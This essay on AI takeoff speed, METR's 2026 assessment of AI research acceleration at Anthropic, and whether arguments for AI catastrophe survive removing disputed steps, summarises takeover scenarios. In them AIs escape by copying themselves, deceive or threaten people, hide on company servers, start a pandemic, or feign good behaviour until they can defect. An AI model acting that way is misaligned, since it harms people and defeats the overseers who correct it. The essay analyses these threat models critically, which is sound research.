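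They give about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The chances of compressing the same amounts into four months are about 40% and 10%. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. It assumes that nobody pauses to understand or test the results, which would slow progress, and that the company adds no chips, which makes the estimate conservative. GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, came out three years before ChatGPT. If the starting point is AI that already matches a company's researchers, another three years' worth of progress would probably meet this reference's definition of a fast takeoff, but the model doesn't estimate how superhuman the result would be, so that remains a judgment.

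### Chips and experiments

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought describe three loops through which AI could improve AI. AI could improve its software, design better chips, or work with robots to produce more chips. The two chip loops correspond to the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile. New factories take years to build and equip, so they could sustain a takeoff but could hardly drive one that lasts months.

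Chip output is already growing quickly without such a loop. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At that rate, quarterly sales grow about 1.6-fold in six months, so a takeoff within six months would have to come mainly from better use of existing chips. Epoch's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) shows that the number of AI agents the world's chips could run can grow faster than chip sales. Newer chips account for much of that increase, and Epoch expects the growth to slow.

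Experiments are the more serious bottleneck. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which uses the same chips that would run the AI researchers. A million brilliant assistants would be of limited use if they all had to wait for a free computer. Economists describe the problem with a formula for how two inputs combine. If research output depends equally on labour *L* and computing power *C*, then

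output = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ describes how easily one input can stand in for the other. Suppose computing power stays fixed while labour grows without limit. With ρ at −1, output can never more than double. With ρ at −0.5 the ceiling is 4 times the original output, and with ρ at −0.2 it is 32 times. As ρ approaches zero the ceiling disappears, and output grows with the square root of labour. Davidson and Houlden use this last case and call it an important assumption. A sceptic can accept the rest of their model and still expect progress to stop accelerating early, simply by choosing a different ρ.

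Nobody has measured ρ well. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), tried to estimate it from the staff and computing power of leading AI companies. They found that labour substitutes easily for computing power in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another, which assumes that experiments must grow with the largest models. The data fit both versions, so the dispute is over whether a small experiment can show that an idea will work in a large model.

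People who expect a fast takeoff reply that AI researchers would waste less computing power. They could choose experiments better, catch mistakes before a run starts and stop hopeless runs early. Better software also reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. These savings are plausible, but each is either a one-off gain or depends on the same small-scale results whose value is in doubt. Davidson and Houlden report that Erdil and Barnett (2025) doubt a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement, which is a little over three doublings.

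### When ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad gives the fullest sceptical argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), which disputes the claim that self-improving AI would keep accelerating until it far surpassed humans. Thorstad argues that progress faces bottlenecks and the physical limits of hardware, and that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

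The 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same decades. The field's *r* was therefore somewhere near 5, far above the threshold, even though each advance took more research than the last. Chip progress never became explosive because the industry's researchers were human, and denser chips did not directly produce more of them. So ideas getting harder to find doesn't settle whether growth would accelerate. That also depends on how quickly they get harder to find, and the rate in chip-making need not hold for AI software.

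Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in what computers can do, for instance at chess. This is close to Yudkowsky's fizzle, and it challenges the Forethought model's assumption that the AI workforce grows in proportion to the quality of its software. That assumption is safe for the number of AIs, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many copies, but it is less safe for how capable each one is. If ten times as much effective computing power makes an AI only slightly better at choosing research directions, the extra copies may still not find what a much cleverer researcher would have found.

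Both objections show that the steady trends in the model need evidence, but neither shows that *r* is below 1 for AI research. Until 2026, there was little evidence about those trends from inside the companies.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best available evidence on step 4 of the loop. However, Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

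According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) summarises the finding more broadly, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the findings may not carry over from well-specified tasks, which have clear answers, to messier work.

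The published figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimates that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

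An increase in speed doesn't show that AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the increase, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Since 80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same number in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

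If the same 80% applied to the estimate of 1.4, AI's contribution would be only about 1.3, which is much less surprising. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. How surprising the result is therefore depends largely on which models belong in the index. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looks only at released models can still see one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, but few outsiders can examine them.

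In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling overall AI progress requires a far larger increase in what researchers get done. Chips contribute part of that progress and have kept growing at roughly the old rate, so software must be advancing two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra ultimately guesses that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, and staff informally report a factor of about 12.

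The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but nothing suggests that people's judgment has improved too. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because of the survey's small sample and question framing. The tenfold figure is also based on the assumption that there is no ceiling on what labour can achieve.

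Cotra's calculation also indicates how large the bottleneck is. If a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity only doubles progress, most of the gain goes into waiting for experiments and looking for harder ideas. METR's central figures, if correct, rule out the tightest version of the compute bottleneck, in which ρ is −1 and software can advance at most twice as fast. With chips and software each contributing half of progress, an overall AI-driven speedup of 1.7 times means software is advancing about 2.4 times as fast. A ceiling of 4 remains possible, and a ceiling of 2 is also possible if the lower estimate of 1.3 for the overall speedup is right.

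METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is its most important finding for the takeoff debate and the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Anthropic also has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra reports that the company told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but she thinks it already has.

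Such thresholds may become harder to apply. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues, including Daniel Kokotajlo (kokotajlod in the exchange about nanofactories), belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved the expected arrival of an AI that replaces a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had changed little, but within three months the forecasts had changed a great deal.

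All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, so they must consider it quite likely that AI will get from the first milestone to the second in less than a year.

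Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the first milestone:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of AI progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
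| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Much of the table relies on Anthropic's progress or the company's own account of it, and the METR report was the largest influence on the forecast. If Anthropic's index exaggerates the acceleration, several of the methods will be wrong in the same direction. Extending a trend also can't reveal a bottleneck that hasn't yet started to slow progress. The full model gives a later date when it is also fitted to a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because the forecasters then infer slower growth.

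Before the report, even the most aggressive version of that model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. The forecasters look for faults in the model but reach no firm conclusion about which one caused the low estimate. The observed speed-up may also be wrong, both because the model gave it such a low probability and because METR's own range of estimates begins at 1.1. The forecasters published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warn of possible modelling errors but think these are very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

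A simple model by Tom Davidson puts superintelligence about a year away if software improvements are enough to sustain the loop. Whether they are enough is disputed. METR's evidence makes it more likely, since a loop that speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 is at least running, but it could be running well below the threshold for sustaining itself. We could tell by checking whether the speed-up keeps growing after AI has taken over the easiest research tasks. Two or three more measurements like METR's, at several companies and with less redaction, could begin to show this.

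### Mathematics, software and the laboratory

AI is already making fast progress in mathematics and programming. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than the total for 1992 to 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days. In both fields a computer can check an attempt almost at once, so an AI can fail thousands of times a day at little cost. AI research shares part of this advantage, but a serious test of a new training method can occupy expensive chips for weeks.

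Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do about 1.2 times as much work. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing. The time savings are the scientists' own estimates, but the growing backlog is what one would expect if AI produced ideas faster than laboratories could test them.

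A discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026 illustrates the gap. The company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), nobody knew in early October what the system does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the finding essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, and suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. However much credit the agents deserve, the search took less than a day, and working out what the system does was taking weeks or longer.

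A simple formula gives the limit. If thinking takes up a share *f* of a project and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If thinking accounts for half the time a project takes, even infinitely fast thinking would only halve the total. This calculation summarizes titotal's argument about nanotechnology.

The formula treats the number of experiments as fixed, but better thinking can reduce it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, now often saves biologists months of measurement. It can do this because it learned from the shapes of well over 100,000 proteins, which laboratories had spent decades determining. No such collection exists for most of the machines in catastrophe scenarios. Robots could run more experiments in parallel, but this helps little when each test depends on the result of the last. AI could therefore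 probably shorten laboratory research a great deal, but the amount varies by project, and nobody has measured it for a whole project from idea to working device.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, because people learn much of what they need to know about a technology only by using it, and institutions limit how fast anyone may experiment when lives are at stake. Their argument is strong for medicines and self-driving cars, which must be shown to work in the real world. It is weaker for research inside an AI company, which can use a better model to work on its own code the day the model finishes training. It is also less reassuring about an AI, or a government, willing to ignore safety rules, although ignoring them would not make a cell culture grow faster or let anyone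 build a chip factory in a month.

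## Checking whether the conclusion needs the disputed step

Nobody has settled whether anyone can build an assembler, how much AI helps a would-be attacker, or how fast a takeoff could be. An evaluator doesn't always have to wait for the answers, because some arguments about AI catastrophe don't need the disputed step. An evaluator can check this by removing the step and seeing how much of the conclusion the remaining steps support.

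To run this deletion test carefully, the evaluator first writes out the full conclusion, including how many people die, how quickly, with how much warning, and whether anyone gets a chance to correct the problem. They then assume the disputed step is false, remove everything that depends on it, and work out the strongest conclusion the remaining steps support. If that falls short of the original conclusion, a defender of the argument has to name a replacement for what was removed and give separate evidence for it.

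Deleting one step can also weaken another. In the six-step threat model near the start, taking "within months" out of step 2 makes step 6 less plausible, even though its wording doesn't change. It is much harder to believe that governments, companies and the public would all fail to react over twenty years than over twenty weeks.

The reason a step fails also affects how much of the rest of the argument survives. A problem specific to carbon chemistry could rule out assemblers without affecting other technologies. But if assemblers are out of reach because laboratory work is slow no matter who directs it, as titotal argued, most other new weapons would be delayed too, and removing only assemblers from the argument would understate the effect of the objection.

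### Yudkowsky's nanomachines

In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently capable AI with even a modest channel to the outside world "will not find it difficult" to gain overwhelming power. In his example, an AI gets online, obtains made-to-order biological molecules with the help of a person who doesn't know who the customer is, and uses them to start a series of tiny factories, each more capable than the last. These eventually produce diamondoid bacteria, which copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

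He calls this a "lower-bound model". A lower bound is a value that a quantity can't fall below. Let *V* stand for the most a superintelligence could achieve by any route, and *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on for what it could achieve by each route separately. Then

*V* = max(*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, …)

Showing that one route reaches a certain level establishes that *V* is at least that high, whether or not the superintelligence takes that route. But if the nanomachines turn out to be infeasible, the example no longer gives any reason to think *V* is that high, though it may still be because of some other route.

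Critics tend to read the scenario as a premise. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* introduces it as the answer some people give when asked how an AI would make sure of destroying humanity, and then examines the chemistry. Defenders say the scenario is an illustration and that objections to the chemistry miss the point. Yudkowsky's text partly supports both readings. He defends a general claim that doesn't mention nanotechnology, but he also writes that the physically attainable lower bounds on nanotechnology are "sufficient to carry the point", which makes the scenario evidence for a premise. An error in an illustration wouldn't weaken the argument, but a reader who loses a piece of evidence should become less confident, by an amount that depends on the remaining evidence.

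Nanotechnology also appears elsewhere in the essay, where Yudkowsky lists several kinds of AI for which the first serious mistake would be fatal. Two of them can build a "nanosystem". Others can hack enough computers to build something smarter than themselves, or can manipulate people like machinery. If nanotechnology is removed from the argument, the hacking and manipulating AIs stay on the list, but they need some other means of killing everyone.

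He also argues that the makers of a safe AI would have to use it for one huge task that stops everyone else from building an unsafe one. His stand-in for that task is using nanomachines to "burn all GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't advocate this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required. An evaluator who assumes that nanomachines can't be built has to apply that assumption to both the attack and the defence. This defence would then be impossible, but a rival's AI would also be less able to destroy the world within months, which was the reason the defence had to be so drastic.

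Yudkowsky's later switch from "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" bacteria makes little difference to the test. He explained that the old word made people worry about the lack of known pathways for mechanosynthesis. The new phrase is less specific, so something is more likely to fit it, but the scenario still requires a tiny self-copying machine far more capable than existing life and an AI able to develop it quickly. The change in wording gives no new reason to believe that either is possible.

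Someone with a background in materials science had proposed dropping the example years earlier in a forum post called *For FAI* (short for "friendly AI"). The post calls molecular nanotechnology a burdensome detail, meaning one that is supposed to make the story sound more plausible even though AI and nanotechnology together are less probable than AI alone. The author found the story less plausible with nanotechnology in it, and says that encountering the reasoning from smart computers to nanobots too early would have led to dismissing the whole subject as science fiction. The author was still "fully convinced" that a smarter-than-human AI could take control of the Earth by manipulating people, rigging elections, making friends and killing enemies.

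The point about probability is correct, but the post gives little argument that ordinary methods would be enough. It also changes the conclusion without acknowledging the change, since taking control of the Earth by winning elections is a different event from everyone dropping dead in the same second.

### How the 2025 book handles the objection

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares had made most of this separation themselves. *We'd Lose*, the online resource page for the sixth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists "impossible sci-fi technology" among the objections that the book answers directly. Part of the answer is an existence proof. According to Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the book describes trees as "self-replicating factories that spin air into wood" and concludes that any intelligence that understood biochemistry deeply enough could build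 such factories for its own purposes. Trees, like living cells, show that self-copying factories are physically possible, but they don't show that an AI could design a new kind quickly.

The book's "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to crack the secrets of DNA. Kraus reports the book's argument that such an AI would extract all the information from existing data, leave wide margins for whatever remained uncertain, and use its earliest experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could save a great deal of time but doubts that it would make microscopic factories easy to build, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

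Understanding AI uses another part of the book to argue against the guess. Yudkowsky and Soares say developers can't control what they grow, and they compare training an AI to evolution, whose particular results nobody could have predicted. Understanding AI objects that living things are complex in the same way, so a superintelligence should also have to run slow experiments on them. This is a fair objection to the idea that a week of pure thought could replace those experiments. It is weaker against the argument about wide margins, since engineers regularly build things that work without being able to predict every detail of their behavior.

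*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another part of the book's online material, contains the clearest statement on whether the conclusion needs the disputed step. After a long defence of nanotechnology, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their guess about it "isn't critical to the argument", and that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no technology could give it an immediate win. They say they deliberately left general-purpose, atomically precise manufacturing out of the takeover in their story, though they still think some technology at least as powerful is the most likely outcome.

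In Kraus's retelling of the story about Sable, the AI steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic and improves itself into a superintelligence. It then invents microscopic factories, which it uses to cover the Earth with power plants and solar panels. Sable has already crippled humanity by that point, so the takeover doesn't depend on the factories. But it does depend heavily on the pandemic, and whether an AI could cause one is also disputed. If an evaluator removes the pandemic too, Sable is still an escaped AI with money, helpers and a growing number of copies, but the story doesn't show how that AI wins. A conclusion may therefore survive the removal of either disputed step alone but not the removal of both.

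The supplement also argues more generally that some route will work. Thousands of failed aircraft designs did not make flight impossible, and "it only takes one success". Yudkowsky and Soares add that sceptics have often been right that a technology was further off than optimists believed, and have tended to be wrong only in saying that it would never come. This is a reasonable argument for eventual success. But humanity's chances of stopping a takeover depend more on how long success takes, and their own summary of history supports the sceptics on timing.

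### Arguments that leave exotic technology out

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, tried to show that AI could win without being smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he assumes an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it. Using figures from an earlier report by Cotra, he calculates that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money and rent computers to run more copies.

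The headcount is rough because it assumes that running a copy takes far less compute than training the model. Newer systems get part of their ability from computing for longer on each problem, so the same hardware can run fewer copies, though even a tenth as many would be an enormous workforce.

Karnofsky postpones the question of motive and supposes that the AIs coordinate against humanity. Since people could attack the sites that house most of the servers, the AIs would need property that is safe from shutdown. He suggests that they might recruit, deceive or threaten people into providing it, or hide their activity on a company's own machines. He expects that by then businesses and armies will have put AI in charge of many robots and weapons. His examples of what the AIs might develop include biological weapons, ordinary military equipment and control of other people's computers, so his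 argument doesn't depend on any one invention.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, assumes even less. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he describes two ways to lose control of AI, and rejects the alternative picture of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise.

The slow scenario starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade someone to vote for a candidate than to help them decide whether they should. As AI gets better at everything measurable, companies, police forces and legislatures hand over more decisions to it, and the measures drift away from what people wanted. People fix the measures for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for them to understand. They may be getting richer throughout, and there may be no point when everyone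 agrees that things have gone wrong.

In his faster version, training sometimes produces systems that seek influence and behave well as long as doing so gains them more of it. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then sets off a chain of failures, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating. Neither version requires a new weapon or a laboratory. The disputed claims are about how training shapes AI systems and how institutions use them, and chemists and virologists can't settle those questions.

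### What the substitutes cost

These arguments support weaker conclusions than the one in *AGI ruin*, and they differ from it in more than speed.

Christiano's slow version doesn't require anyone to die. He imagines people eventually spreading to other stars, with present human values as one minor influence among many. Humanity would permanently lose control over the future but would not go extinct. Someone who first argues that everyone will die, then switches to this version when somebody disputes that the nanomachines are feasible, is defending a different conclusion.

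Ordinary means also take time and leave traces. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents of AI systems causing trouble before any takeover, and Christiano expects individual systems to fail badly occasionally. Neither finds this very reassuring. Karnofsky points out that civil wars and revolutions have warning signs too, and that people quickly start fighting once they see a chance of winning. Christiano worries that a society good at stamping out small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten it into doing more. So "without warning" becomes something like "with warnings that people may misread", and better monitoring can reduce the danger.

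An AI that relies on human allies also risks one of them changing their mind or revealing the plan, and an AI without its own industry needs people to keep the power stations running. Understanding AI adds that the defenders would have their own AI, so the contest would be between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power doesn't help if the AIs side with one another. Dropping the exotic technology from the argument has therefore shifted much of the dispute from chemistry to whether separately trained systems would cooperate against their users.

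"No second chance" can mean two things. In Christiano's sudden version, people have no opportunity to correct course afterwards, and the scenario uses no nanotechnology. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because they won't learn enough from less dangerous systems beforehand.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, dispute the stronger claim in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They see a long continuum between powerless agents and agents that can take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, because nobody could easily shut it down but it could not conquer humanity. They argue that if AI passes through that middle range, people can watch for problems and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply by comparing AI to captive dragons, which will roast their keepers once grown, however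 slowly they grew.

A gradual rise doesn't remove the day when AI systems could first win, so the point about the dragons is fair. But a gradual rise does affect how much people have learned by then, and how closely the last systems they tested resemble the first ones that could defeat them. A technology that turns a small lead into total victory would make the gap between those systems much wider. Without such a technology, the claim that earlier experience will be of little use needs a separate argument, and Kraus could not find one in the book.

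The table lists six conclusions and the steps each one needs. "Nanomachines" includes any other new technology that is equally powerful and quick to build.

| Conclusion | Nanomachines? | Fast takeoff? | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with AI help kills a great many people | No | No | AI gives real uplift to novices or to skilled teams |
| Humanity gradually loses control of its future | No | No | Institutions hand over decisions and can't take them back |
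| AIs of human-level ability defeat humanity by force | No | No, but it would help | The AIs cooperate, protect their servers and acquire weapons |
| A takeover comes without warning | Yes, unless the AI already controls enough weapons | Probably | Nobody detects the preparations |
| The first serious failure is also the last | Probably | Yes, or some other sudden jump in power | Tests on weaker systems teach too little |
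| Everyone dies at almost the same moment | Yes | No, but it would help | The AI can do without human workers, or doesn't care about surviving |

The top row shows that the test can also split a claim into separate arguments. Deleting the claim that AI helps novices removes the argument that AI greatly increases the number of possible attackers, but not the argument that AI helps skilled teams build something worse, which rests on different evidence.

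Whether a weaker conclusion is good enough depends on its use. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that shuts down all research that could lead to superintelligence. Much of the case for that treaty depends on the fifth row, because if people could learn from early failures, a slower and more closely supervised programme might be enough. The case for testing AI systems, securing laboratories and watching for incidents depends only on the first three rows, so a reader who thinks diamondoid bacteria are nonsense can still accept it.

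### When every refuted route has a replacement

A critic may find this exasperating. After the critic has spent months on the chemistry of diamond, the defender says the AI would use something else. If the critic refutes that too, the defender says a superintelligence would think of something no human has. It begins to look as if no discovery could count against the argument.

Barnett and colleagues make this complaint about the book, though mostly about its claims that AI will have alien motives. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the weaker systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, without demanding to see the superintelligence itself. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares have instead explained each new observation after the fact. They compare the reasoning to arguing that a colleague who brings cookies to the office may be planning to poison everyone,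 because many different goals could lead a person to share food.

The complaint applies only partly to physical routes. No finite list of failed examples can refute the claim that some route to overpowering humanity exists, or establish the claim that none does, though a single working route would refute the second claim. Both claims are legitimate to make, and whether the complaint is sound depends on whether the defender's confidence responds to evidence. It is sound against someone who offered nanomachines as a main reason for expecting defeat and is exactly as confident after giving them up. That person either had other reasons all along, and should now give them, or was never relying on evidence about technology. The complaint is unsound against Karnofsky, who published his alternative with its assumptions stated, so that a critic can attack the number of copies, the supply of safe servers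 or the cooperation between AIs.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes a different reply from Yudkowsky and Soares. They call predicting that Stockfish, a chess program, will beat a human champion an "easy call", and predicting its moves a "hard call". In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they apply this distinction to technology. They write that the particular inventions in the chapter that ends Sable's story are speculative, but that it is easier to claim that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics.

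They are right that a forecaster can know the outcome without knowing the method, and demanding the exact method from someone who predicts defeat by a far stronger opponent asks for too much. But the chess forecast is an easy call because people have played the games. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, explains how ratings turn past results into odds. titotal's own chance of beating a master works out at about 1 in 500, and of beating Magnus Carlsen at about 1 in 24,000. Carlsen's rating there is 2853 and Stockfish's is 3549. The usual formula gives the weaker player an expected share of the points equal to

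1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

where *d* is the difference in rating. With a difference of 696, Carlsen could expect a little under 2%. The figure is crude at such large gaps, but anyone who doubts it can arrange a match. The prediction says nothing about the moves and is still easy to test.

Chess gives both players equal forces, complete information and fixed rules. A conflict between humanity and a superintelligence would start differently, and nobody has a rating for how the two compare. Understanding AI objects that an AI trying to take over the world would begin with far fewer resources than the governments and companies opposing it. Windows on Theory, a computer science blog, adds that people in a real conflict can use every tool they have, which chess doesn't allow. Even in chess, whether the stronger player can easily be predicted to win depends on how much each side starts with, since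 a grandmaster with plenty of time can beat the best program if the program starts without its queen.

The reply is therefore sound when the forecaster has a record of similar contests, or when the stronger side has so many independent ways to win that blocking several hardly matters. It works best for a superintelligence that already runs much of the economy. It is much weaker for one confined to a few data centres, because that AI may have no way to win, however skilled it is.

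Critics can argue against many routes at once by finding something that all of them need. Every physical takeover requires energy, materials, time for experiments and computers that nobody switches off. A good argument that one of these would be too scarce or too slow also counts against routes nobody has thought of yet, just as the second law of thermodynamics counts against perpetual motion machines nobody has designed.

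Defenders can make "some technology or other" more definite. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes working out detailed engineering pathways to technologies such as nanotechnology, with explicit assumptions about AI. People might ask how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive with many AIs that match human ability and work at human speed, and then with AIs that work a hundred times faster. An answer would have to include estimates of how many experiments each stage takes and how long each one lasts. Laboratory results like those on silicon could then show that these estimates were too high or too low.

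## Reading disagreement among experts

Very few readers can check an estimate of how many experiments a nanofactory would need, or whether a simulated tool would release its carbon. The rest have to rely on specialists, who disagree in all three disputes. Before choosing between two specialists, an outsider should ask what each one is an expert in.

Theoretical physicists and chemists are the best people to ask whether the laws of nature permit a device and, less reliably, whether a design would work if built. Experimentalists know what a laboratory can do. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014*, Moriarty called silicon more promising than diamond-like materials because it is easier to prepare large, flat areas of silicon with few defects. A theorist might never have thought of that, and the successes of 2025 and 2026 were on silicon.

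Moriarty also guessed that, optimistically, human researchers might build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years. No one knows from laboratory experience what a far better researcher could do with the same microscopes, so anyone who cites this estimate against a superintelligence scenario needs a separate argument that the AI would face the same delays. AI researchers can't make that argument alone, since few of them know why a surface takes so long to prepare.

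Specialists can also misjudge questions closely related to their field. Virologists know how hard virology is, but superforecasters, who are generalists, predicted more accurately how novices would do in the 2025 laboratory trial.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015*, Drexler suggested that parts of a nanofactory project might run counter to the intuitions of chemists and biologists, and would need a style of systems engineering that small laboratories lack. This may be true, but it also conveniently disqualifies most of his critics. Someone who argues this way should say who is qualified to judge and what those people concluded.

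### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts without becoming one. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the two experts give, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who can assess experts think of them, including through degrees and prizes
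- their interests and biases
- their track records

A layperson often can't judge the premises of a technical argument but can see whether an objection gets an answer. When Smalley asked Drexler for an actual chemistry and Drexler referred him to a book and some computer studies, any reader could tell that Drexler had cited no experiments. But this kind of evidence also favours people who are good at debating.

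Counting heads is less useful than it seems. Suppose one expert has asserted a claim and a second person then agrees. How much the agreement adds depends on the ratio

P(second agrees | first asserts it, and it is true) / P(second agrees | first asserts it, and it is false)

A disciple who repeats whatever the first expert says agrees whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. If a colleague always accepts the first expert's true claims and catches half of the false ones, the ratio is 2, so the colleague's agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true.

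The Royal Society's 2004 report, as GiveWell quotes it, said that "most of the scientific community" believed self-replicating nanorobots to be impossible. Ten years later, Moriarty told GiveWell that it was hard to find nanoscientists who knew much about Drexler's work. Their general knowledge of surfaces and molecules gives their opinion some weight, but a majority that hasn't read the proposal is much weaker evidence than its size suggests. The same caution applies to supporters of the technology and to people who worry about it. A problem profile written for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, treats the risks of atomically precise manufacturing as potentially important. But it draws largely on GiveWell's review and one forum post, so the profile and the review are not two independent opinions.

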